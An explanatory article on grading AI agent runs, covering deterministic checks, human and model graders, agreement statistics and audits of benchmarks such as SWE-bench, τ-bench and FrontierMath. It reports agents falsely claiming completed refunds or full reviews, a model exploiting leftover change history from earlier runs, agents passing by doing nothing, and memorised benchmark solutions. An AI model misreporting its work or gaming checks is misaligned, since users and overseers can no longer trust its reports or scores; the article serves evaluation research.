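# How AI behaviour is graded: deterministic, human, statistical, model-based and mixed methods

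## What a grader decides, and from what evidence

In AI testing, grading is the step that turns a record of what a system did into a verdict on whether it succeeded. Grading a multiple-choice test is almost trivial because a program can count the answers that match a key. An AI agent, a language model that calls software tools and acts through them over many steps, leaves no single answer to compare with a key. It may have edited files, moved money or told a customer something untrue, and somebody has to decide which of these count towards the verdict.

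That decision goes wrong fairly often. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how a pass relates to real success in seven of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments on a draft guide to automated evaluation until March 2026. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

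### The parts of a graded run

A task is one test with fixed inputs and a definition of success. A run, which some authors call a "trial", is one attempt at the task by an AI system. The transcript is the full record of the run, including messages, tool calls and tool results. The end state is what is true in the environment after the run, such as whether a database contains a particular row. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the difference between transcript and end state with a flight-booking agent that may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation.

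The grader is the program, person, statistical procedure, model or combination of these that decides whether the run succeeded. Its evidence basis is the material it may look at when it decides. Human and model graders usually also apply a set of written criteria, called a rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, defines a rubric more strictly as a set of discrete scoring levels, each with explicit criteria, which evaluators develop with domain experts.

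### The refund example

Suppose an online shop has charged a customer $40 twice for one order. The customer writes to the shop's support agent, an AI system that can look up orders, check identity, issue refunds and send messages. Under the shop's policy, the agent must confirm the customer's identity before refunding anything, may issue refunds under $100 on its own, and should tell customers that refunds take five days to arrive.

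The agent looks up the order, finds the two charges and issues a $40 refund. It runs the identity check only after issuing the refund, and the customer passes. It ends with a message promising the money "today".

Afterwards the database holds one refund of $40, and the customer's record is marked "identity verified", so a snapshot of the end state shows no errors. A grader can detect the wrong order of the two steps only from the sequence of tool calls, and the wrong promise only from the message, so its verdict depends on which of these it is allowed to see.

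| Evidence available to the grader | Question it can settle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | Did the agent report a refund? | Pass |
| Final database | Is there one refund of $40, under the $100 limit? | Pass |
| Ordered tool calls and the policy | Did the identity check come before the refund? | Fail |
| Closing message and the policy | Did the customer hear the right delivery time? | Fail |
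| All of these together | Did the agent fix the charge and follow policy throughout? | Fail |

Each of these graders is correct about the evidence it checked. The database check may satisfy the customer, who wants $40 back, but it won't satisfy the person responsible for fraud at the shop, because the same steps would have paid an impostor.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, grades roughly as described in the table's second row. It simulates retail and airline support tasks, with a language model playing the customer. Its grader compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for required strings, such as a price. Yao, Shinn and colleagues wrote every task so that only one database outcome was possible, which let them replace slow and noisy human judgment with a simple comparison. They acknowledge that a pass may be "necessary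 but not sufficient", because an agent could violate policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how much that matters. They took τ-bench runs from three models and gave a model grader the policy and the whole transcript as well. A pass then counted only if the run also met six conditions, among them that the agent's actions obeyed the policy and that its statements about the policy were correct. The refund run would fail both. Between 27% and 78% of the original passes, depending on model and domain, failed at least one condition. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3's pass rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, so Kimi-K2-Thinking now scored higher.

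The researchers read all 131 passing airline runs that the model grader had rejected and confirmed about 94% of the rejections, but reading rejected runs cannot reveal violations that the grader missed. Under the six conditions, a small misstatement also counts as much as an unauthorised payment. The range is therefore a better measure of how much the verdict changes with the evidence and the standard than of how many runs were harmful.

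Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced rather than requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. That seems right when the designers merely expected a particular sequence, but in the refund case the policy fixes the order, so the order is part of the task.

### Why the agent's own report does not settle the matter

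The agent's closing message is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is weak evidence of success because agents write much the same message after failed runs. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 support runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, using the database check as the reference. In just under half of the airline and retail failures, the agent claimed to have completed the action. In one example, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database.

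Most runs in that collection succeeded, so most claims of success were presumably true. A grader that accepted every such claim would look accurate overall but would still pass at least 616 of the 1,730 failures.

The problem also occurs outside customer service and persists in newer models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the files the agent had opened. A file counted as touched if the agent read even one distinctive line of it, yet agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. It explicitly and falsely claimed a full review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the gap in 27.5%, with a model grader distinguishing the two.

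An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive. Often it has evidence that it completed an intermediate step and reports the whole task as complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but had pushed to a different branch from the one the requested change was tracking. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers fed a browser agent a forged success response after it submitted a product return. The agent declared the job finished without checking the order's status.

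Different kinds of claims need different kinds of evidence, so the closing message still belongs in the evidence basis. It cannot establish that the refund exists, but it is the only direct evidence of what the customer was told.

### Five methods of grading

A deterministic check is a program with fixed rules, such as a query that passes the run if the refunds table has exactly one new row for $40. A human grader reads some or all of the evidence and judges it using a rubric or their own expertise. A statistical method estimates a property of many runs or verdicts, such as the share of refunds in which the identity check came first. A model grader is a language model that reads the run, usually with a rubric, and returns a verdict. A mixed scheme uses a rule to combine the results of several of these methods.

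Anthropic names only three types of grader: code-based, model-based and human. That list is reasonable for grading a single run, but the shop also needs to know how often the agent pays before checking identity so that it can decide whether to keep the agent. Reading one refund transcript can't show whether this happens once in a thousand runs or every other time. A conclusion about a rate can also be wrong even when every run is graded correctly, because there were too few runs. Statistical methods therefore differ from the other three in the evidence they use and the errors they make. In its report AI 800-3, NIST fitted a family of regression models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to state the uncertainty of such scores more precisely.

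In a mixed scheme, the rule for combining verdicts can change the result. Anthropic's guide includes a sample evaluation for a refund much like this one. It combines a rubric for empathy and clarity, a check that the refund went through, a list of required tool calls and a limit of ten turns. The list requires an identity check and a refund of at most $100 but doesn't specify their order, so an agent that paid before checking identity could satisfy it. Suppose the shop grades the refund run on whether the refund exists, the amount is within the limit, the identity check came first and the message was correct. The run meets two of these four criteria. It fails if all four are required but passes if half are enough, even though the individual verdicts are the same.

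### Validity, repeatability and reproducibility

Validity is whether the verdict measures the success people care about. The query on the refunds table is a valid measure of whether the shop issued the refund, but a poor measure of whether the agent can handle refunds safely. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates task success. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Some τ-bench airline tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct end state is then an unchanged database, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

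Grading is repeatable if the same grader gives the same verdict when it grades the same stored run again. It is reproducible if a different person, laboratory or grader version reaches the same verdict by following the written procedure. The distinction comes from the science of measurement. The vocabulary entry *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. For reproducibility, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and JCGM asks that a specification state what changed and what did not.

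A grader can have both properties and still lack validity. The refunds query would pass the refund run every time, in any laboratory with a copy of the database, even though the identity check came late. A vague rubric can instead make graders disagree. Two support managers may well disagree on whether the agent "handled the refund properly", but they would have little room to disagree on whether "the identity check precedes the refund call".

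To test a grader's repeatability, we re-grade, which means giving it the same stored run again. Re-running gives the agent the task again, and this time it might check identity first. When Yao and colleagues re-ran their retail tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single run but passed all eight runs of a task only about 25% of the time. Their grader applies a fixed rule, so the inconsistency came from the agent and the simulated customer. With a model grader, a changed verdict after a re-run could come from differences in the run or in the grading, and only re-grading the stored run can isolate the grader's share.

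### Measuring a grader's errors

A false pass is a failed run that the grader marks as a success, and a false fail is a successful run that it marks as a failure. Both depend on what counts as success. If the shop requires the refund run to follow its full policy, the database query gives the run a false pass. If the shop requires only that the money be returned, a strict policy check gives the same run a false fail.

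Two rates describe how often a grader makes each error:

Sensitivity = true successes that the grader passes ÷ all true successes

Specificity = true failures that the grader fails ÷ all true failures

Treating the agent's own report as a grader shows why one needs both. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test in which agents write code to control robots, each agent could state whether it had succeeded, and an independent verifier supplied the reference verdict. In one set of 75 attempts the agent correctly claimed success on 54 of 55 true successes and correctly admitted failure on 14 of 20 true failures, which puts sensitivity at 98% and specificity at 70%. In another set the counts were 36 of 37 and 14 of 38. Sensitivity barely moved, while the share of failures that the agent admitted fell to 37%. (An attempt could also end with no claim at all, so the remaining failures are not necessarily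 all false claims of success.)

Sensitivity and specificity require a trusted reference. Where none exists, evaluators often measure how far two graders agree, and raw agreement is misleading when most runs pass, because two careless graders who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of runs on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes a run. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Take two graders and 100 invented refund runs:

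| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First grader fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 85 runs, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would pass a run with probability 0.88 × 0.87, or about 0.766, and both would fail it with probability 0.12 × 0.13, or about 0.016, so pₑ is about 0.781. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. It is low because the graders agree on only five of the 20 runs that at least one of them failed, which are the runs that matter most to the shop.

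A high kappa doesn't mean that either grader is right. Two graders who look only at the refunds table would agree perfectly and both miss the late identity check. Kappa also depends on the mix of runs in the sample. Advani compared automatic labels with human ones on 200 failed runs, half labelled as false claims of success and half as honest failures, and found 91.5% agreement. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is only about 50%, so the formula gives a kappa of about 0.83 (Advani reports 0.86). Even the invented graders, who agreed on 85% of runs, would have a kappa of 0.70 if each had passed half the runs.

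## Deterministic checks: answer keys, tests, state checks and proof checkers

In a deterministic check, someone decides how to judge the outcome before the run and writes that judgment as a rule. Grading then only requires executing the rule, which is fast, cheap and easy to debug, and Anthropic recommends such checks wherever a task allows them. However, the rule's author has to describe in advance everything that should count as success, and the rule still returns a result when an agent does something the author did not think of, which happens often.

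### What each kind of check reads

The simplest check compares the agent's final answer with a stored one, either as text or as a number within some tolerance. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses an elaborate version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model submits a short Python function, and the grader runs it to obtain the answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. Because this kind of check covers only the answer, a lucky guess passes, and so does a correct answer from a faulty argument.

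Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The best-known benchmark built on them is SWE-bench, which OpenAI describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each task comes from a resolved bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The agent receives the text of the request and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and must start passing, while others already pass and must keep passing, which guards against fixes that break something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. Tests don't show how the code behaves on other inputs or whether it is readable. A project's maintainers may still refuse a change that passes them all.

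An end-state query reads the environment after the run. Anthropic describes two examples. WebArena, a test of browser agents, checks the address and content of the final page, and for tasks that change data it also checks the backend to confirm, for example, that an order exists. OSWorld, in which agents control a whole operating system, inspects files, application settings, databases and elements of the screen. An end-state query does not show how the state came about, and it misses changes to any part of the environment that its author did not include. A query that checks only for a refund row will not detect that the agent also deleted the customer's address, but a comparison of the whole database, like τ-bench's, would.

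Checks on tool calls examine the transcript to see which tools the agent called, with what arguments and in what order. They do not cover what the agent told the customer, and unless they also examine the result of a call, they show only that the agent made it. A rule that one event must come before another is less rigid than a full list of steps, because the agent can do anything else in between.

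A proof checker verifies that each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, follows from the definitions and axioms. It needs no expected answer, because any valid proof of the stated theorem passes. It does not check whether the theorem expresses what the mathematician meant.

### The refund run as three checks

For the customer whom the shop charged twice, the shop could write these rules:

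| Check | Rule | Refund run |
|---|---|---|
| End state | The refunds table has exactly one new row for this order, and the amount is $40.00 | Pass |
| Order of calls | Before the first refund call, an identity check on the same customer returned "passed" | Fail |
| Message | The closing message contains the words "five days" | Fail |

Small differences in a rule's wording can change which behaviour passes. If the first rule required "at least one new row", an agent that refunded both charges would pass. If the second required only that an identity check came first, an agent would pass even if it paid a customer who had failed the check.

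The message rule is the weakest. It fails "Your money will arrive in 5 days", which is correct, and passes "You won't have to wait five days, it will be there today", which gives the customer the wrong date. Accepting more phrasings would reduce the first kind of error, but a word search doesn't establish what a sentence means. Fixed rules are much better suited to checking a row in a table or the position of a call in a log.

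### Checks that are too narrow

A narrow check can fail correct work. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' own code and data. Anthropic reports that the benchmark's grader expected 96.124991… and penalised an answer of "96.12".

The benchmark did have a tolerance. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, its developers explain that they ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further result should fall. For three results, the standard formula for such an interval is

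mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the results and 4.30 comes from Student's t distribution. This works if the results vary a little. If the code returns exactly the same number each time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so that any rounding becomes an error.

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%, but only 17 of those 53 points came from grading fixes. The score first rose to 78% when Anthropic's Claude Code replaced the benchmark's own scaffold, the software through which a model calls tools and works on a task. The benchmark's developers then read Opus 4.5's answers on eight disputed tasks, graded all eight as correct, and removed a ninth task that nobody could complete any longer, which brought the score to 95%. The best earlier score, 51% for Opus 4.1, came from the old scaffold and grading, so the gap between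 51% and 95% reflects changes in the model, the scaffold and the grading.

These faults had been in the benchmark from the beginning, when the best agents scored about 20%, but they became visible only once agents were good enough to reach correct answers in ways the developers had not expected. Such faults are easier to notice with stronger agents because they take more points off their scores. Suppose that a tenth of a benchmark's tasks, spread evenly, reject valid answers. An agent that can solve 20% of the tasks loses about two points. One that can solve 95% loses nearly ten, about twice as many as it loses through its own failures.

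Unit tests can be narrow in the same way. One SWE-bench task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the request. A correct solution that uses any other name fails at the import, before the tests check what the code does. Anthropic gives a similar example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task requires a script without specifying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, the agent can fail through no fault of its own.

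### Checks that are too loose

A loose check passes work that is incomplete or wrong. In an extreme case, an agent could pass some τ-bench airline tasks with empty replies. More often, tests cover part of a requested feature and an agent builds only that part.

A check detects a sign of success, and an agent can sometimes produce that sign without doing the task. It may tailor its work to the test or find the answer somewhere the designers forgot to look. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the saved history of code changes from earlier runs. The fault was that the environment contained information the designers assumed was missing, though the tests themselves may have been good.

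Loose checks are probably harder to find than narrow ones, because developers have a reason to investigate a failed run, especially one by their own model, but people rarely read the transcript of a run that passed. The CORE-Bench corrections began with tasks that a strong agent had failed, and a review that starts there will mostly find false fails.

### Checks that contradict the task

A check sometimes rewards something other than what the instructions specify. According to Anthropic, this happened with several tasks in the benchmark run by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The instructions told agents to optimise until they reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Claude models stopped at the target, as instructed, and lost credit, while models that ignored the target did better. An error like this can rank a less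 obedient model above a more obedient one.

SWE-bench has a related fault because of how its developers assembled it. A programmer working on the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems in one change and wrote tests for all three, but the benchmark task describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The right grade is less clear for a flight-booking task in τ²-bench. Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's author had planned, but the evaluation as written failed the run. Anthropic considers the agent's solution better for the user. The airline might well disagree, in which case the fail was correct and the policy needs rewriting. The check can't resolve this because its author had not decided whether loopholes were allowed.

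Two easy checks catch some of these faults before any agent attempts the task. A reference solution, known to be correct, should pass, and an empty attempt should fail. SWE-bench has both checks built in, because its tests come with the programmer's original fix and some of them must fail on the unmodified code. These checks are not enough, however, because tests that pass the reference solution may still reject other correct answers.

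### How common faulty tests are: OpenAI's two audits

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the original benchmark. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tests, and in February it recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

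| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Audit published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task, with a second team re-checking each flagged issue | Five engineers per task; separately, AI agents with a researcher making the final judgment |
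| Judged faulty | 59.4% of the 138 | 200 tasks (27.4% of 731) in the agent review; 249 (34.1%) in the engineers' review |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had trouble with them. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. This is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Of the 138 problems, 35.5% had tests that required unstated implementation details, 18.8% had tests for functions that the description did not specify, and 5.1% had other faults.

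A faulty test of this kind can also end up measuring what a model remembers from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the software being fixed, so its training data evidently included the later version. A model without that knowledge could write a good fix and still fail the tests. OpenAI found signs that all the leading models it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions, and it has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

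The audit of SWE-bench Pro was broader, because its filter covered the whole public set. It also looked for loose tests, and the engineers' review and the agent review differed most on these. The engineers named poor coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the agent review. Reviewing tests with AI agents may therefore miss many false passes, although the engineers were also more likely overall to call a task broken.

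OpenAI estimates, without outside verification, that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true figure could be higher or lower. The engineers examined only tasks that the filter had already marked as suspicious, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. They also never saw the other 445 tasks, where the filter could have missed problems.

A model can still pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on these 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the agent review's count, only 531 tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may be due to loose tests, and others to a lucky guess at an unstated requirement or a remembered solution. Finding the model's true score would therefore require removing the broken tasks and recalculating the pass rate on the rest, not just subtracting them from the failures.

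### What "deterministic" requires

A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same stored run only if everything else that affects the verdict also stays fixed. A query on a saved copy of the database nearly meets this condition with little effort. Unit tests take more effort because grading requires running the agent's code again.

The grader should use its own copy of the test files, since an agent that can edit a project's files may also be able to edit its tests. The software environment can also affect results. OpenAI reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on whether they ran on Linux or Windows, or on the version of Python. The usual remedy is a container image, a packaged copy of the system and its software that behaves much the same on any machine.

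The software libraries inside the container need to be kept at fixed versions. FrontierMath's instructions list eight libraries with exact version numbers. Anything the check fetches from outside the container is another risk. The task that CORE-Bench's developers removed had become impossible because it depended on a dataset at a web address that no longer worked.

Time limits and dates can make a check give different results for the same work. FrontierMath allows an answer function 30 seconds on ordinary hardware, and a function that takes 29 seconds on one machine may exceed the limit on a slower one. If the shop's check requires the refund to carry today's date, a run that passes on the day of the refund will fail when someone re-grades it the next morning. The check should compare the refund's date with the date of the run, or the container's clock should be set to that date.

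Anthropic advises starting each run in a clean environment, because files and cached data left over from earlier runs can help or hinder an agent, and a shortage of memory can make several runs fail together. Those failures share one cause, so counting them separately overstates the evidence against the agent.

### Answer keys have versions

An answer key can be wrong, and correcting it changes the scores of models that have not changed. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI released the corrected set on 12 June, after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

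In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43 of the original 50. If all 19 errors had made the keyed answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the first version and 100% on the second. Real models gained less. A blog post by the agency Digital Applied, *FrontierMath v2* (2026), reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed broadly the same. The old key may therefore have been good enough for ranking models but a poor measure of how much of the mathematics each could do.

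Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. If only the answer key to a problem changed, the evaluator can re-grade the stored answers. If the wording also changed, the evaluator has to run the model again, because its old answer was to a different question. Epoch AI has kept the first version available, but all except twelve of the current problems are private, so outsiders can check few of the corrections.

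### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checkers are the strictest deterministic graders in use. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes one in detail. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each is stated in Lean, and a model must prove either the statement or its negation.

The grading program, Comparator, takes a trusted copy of the statement and an untrusted submission and compiles each in isolation. The submission must prove exactly the trusted statement, with every definition it depends on unchanged. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, so it cannot assume the result. Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies each step, must also recheck the whole proof from the start. The agent and Comparator run in separate containers, and only the text of the proof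 passes between them, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation around it.

Under these rules, with one attempt per conjecture and limits of $300 and 72 hours, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. False passes should be very rare, but a model may fail even after finding a correct argument because it runs out of budget while translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument relies on known results that Lean's mathematical library lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

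A proof checker's certificate covers only the formal statement, so a person has to check whether that statement matches the problem a mathematician had in mind. The mismatch can be as small as one letter. In *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, a forum thread on OpenAI's early work with Lean, Bailey (2022) pointed out a theorem in which an assumption about a function g had been written as one about f. Lean would check a proof of the mistaken theorem just as strictly as a proof of the intended one.

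Ambiguous language causes subtler trouble. Erdős's problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several technical meanings. An AI agent in an earlier project disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. All three are reasonable translations of the English. Even proof checking, the strictest form of automatic grading, therefore depends on an expert's interpretation of the problem. For the new benchmark, Bloom chose among existing formal versions where there were several, and he reviewed each of the 18 statements that the team had translated automatically.

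Both difficulties arose on a larger scale when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model wrote them, and they were grouped into 372 families of results. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

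Most of the results have no Lean version, so for these readers have only the written argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to prove correct or repairable but thinks that some of the unformalised proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Formalising them would help with logical errors, but it would not show that a result is new or important, or that a paper cites earlier work correctly. OpenAI had to fix citations, among other things, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

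A Lean proof may not support the paper that accompanies it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and that formalisation and verification took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen believes that the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has verified only the proof in the code, and mathematicians still have to check the one in the paper.

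## Human graders: agreement, expertise and the wording of the question

Human graders can judge by reading some things that a word search or a proof checker cannot, such as whether a message gives the customer the right date or whether a theorem states the intended problem. They know what a task is for, so they can recognise a good result that nobody described in advance and a bad one that meets every written condition. A support manager also knows that a customer who expects money today will probably write again tomorrow, even though that information is in neither the database nor the policy.

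People also disagree, and much of the work in human grading goes into finding out how often and why.

### How a human grading exercise works

The organisers first recruit people who know the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Its experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. For the refund run, the shop would want managers who have dealt with both refunds and fraud.

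The organisers then write guidelines, which cover what evidence to read, what counts as a pass and how to handle awkward cases they can foresee. Graders practise on a few runs that the organisers have already graded, and talk through their mistakes. The results exclude those runs.

The organisers then blind the graders by removing anything that identifies the system behind a run, because a grader may favour one company's model. This is hard to do completely. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders also should not see each other's verdicts or the result of an automatic check.

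At least two people grade each run independently, ideally taking the runs in random order, and write down their reasons. The organisers measure agreement before the graders discuss the runs, since discussion will raise agreement even if the guidelines were unclear. To settle disagreements, the organisers can let the graders talk, ask a senior person to decide or take a majority vote among three graders. A majority vote is quick, but it gives the same result for a two-to-one split as for a unanimous decision, so the individual verdicts are worth keeping.

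If several disagreements are about the same point, the guidelines probably lack a rule for it. The organisers can add one, but they then have to re-grade the earlier runs, or the results will mix two standards.

### Two managers and one refund

Suppose the shop asks two managers to read the whole transcript and judge whether the agent "handled the refund properly". The first passes the run because the shop owed the customer $40, the customer turned out to be genuine and nobody lost anything. The second fails it because the agent paid before confirming the customer's identity.

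The two graders agree on every fact, but one is grading how the run turned out and the other how the agent behaved, and the wording of the question allows both. One sentence in the guidelines would settle the disagreement: "Fail any run in which a refund comes before a passed identity check, even if the customer passes the check later."

The remaining disagreement is about the promise of money "today". Under the policy, the agent *must* check identity but only *should* mention the five days, and a manager could reasonably read "should" as advice. The guidelines need a second sentence stating whether a wrong date is enough to fail a run. Either answer would make the managers agree, but the shop has to choose one.

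### Agreement among experts: GDPval

GDPval shows how much carefully recruited graders still disagree. Each task is to produce a piece of real work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Experts in the occupation looked at the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. For each of 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts per model and had three experts grade each attempt. An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time.

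They scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and defined the agreement between two experts as

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

averaged over pairs of experts. The result was 70.8%. This is not the share of identical verdicts, because a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. It also includes agreement by chance. Two experts who tossed coins and never declared a tie would reach 50%, so on that baseline the experts were only about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

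Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. Chance alone would produce some of this higher agreement, because experts preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time. Two graders who picked it at random at that rate would agree on about 78% of comparisons, leaving ties aside.

OpenAI also trained a model to grade in the experts' place. It agreed with them 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with each other (70.8%). The gap looks small mostly because the experts' own agreement is modest. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the model a full substitute. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later used language models as judges on the same tasks, and any two of three such models gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of cases. Those are rates of exact matches, so they aren't directly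 comparable with the experts' 70.8%.

In a second exercise, Patwardhan and colleagues took the cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to the human's and asked other experts how bad it was. In about 23% of ratings, these experts reversed the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work. In another 29% or so, they called it bad or catastrophic, with about 3% in the catastrophic group. In the rest, nearly half, they called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. They knew the first verdict, since one of their options was to disagree with it, and knowing it may have made some reluctant to disagree.

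Work that loses a comparison in GDPval is therefore often still usable. This matters when judging whether a model can do a job, because "Which is better?" and "Is this good enough?" can have different answers for the same document.

### Rewriting the question: Emergence WebVoyager

The experts in GDPval had to weigh accuracy, layout and relevance at once, so some disagreement was likely. People also disagree about simpler-looking web tasks when the wording is loose. WebVoyager is a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites such as Amazon and Google Flights. For *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people audit every task separately and found many that graders could read in more than one way.

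One task is to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre. A grader could expect a completed reservation, although the people who wrote the task usually only wanted the agent to find a hotel. Another task is to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing. Some graders would pass the run once the agent had searched, while others would expect it to name a paper.

Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark as 535 tasks. They changed "book" to "find" and named the website the agent must use in every task. More than 75 tasks had contained fixed dates, many now past, so the new version calculates dates from the day of the test. Each task has written criteria for acceptable answers and required actions. The criteria matter as much as the new wording, because the hotel task still asks for a "highly-rated" hotel and someone has to decide what rating is high enough. The rules also allow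 a person to help the agent past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. Earlier evaluators had sometimes counted a CAPTCHA as the agent's failure, and often did not report how they handled them.

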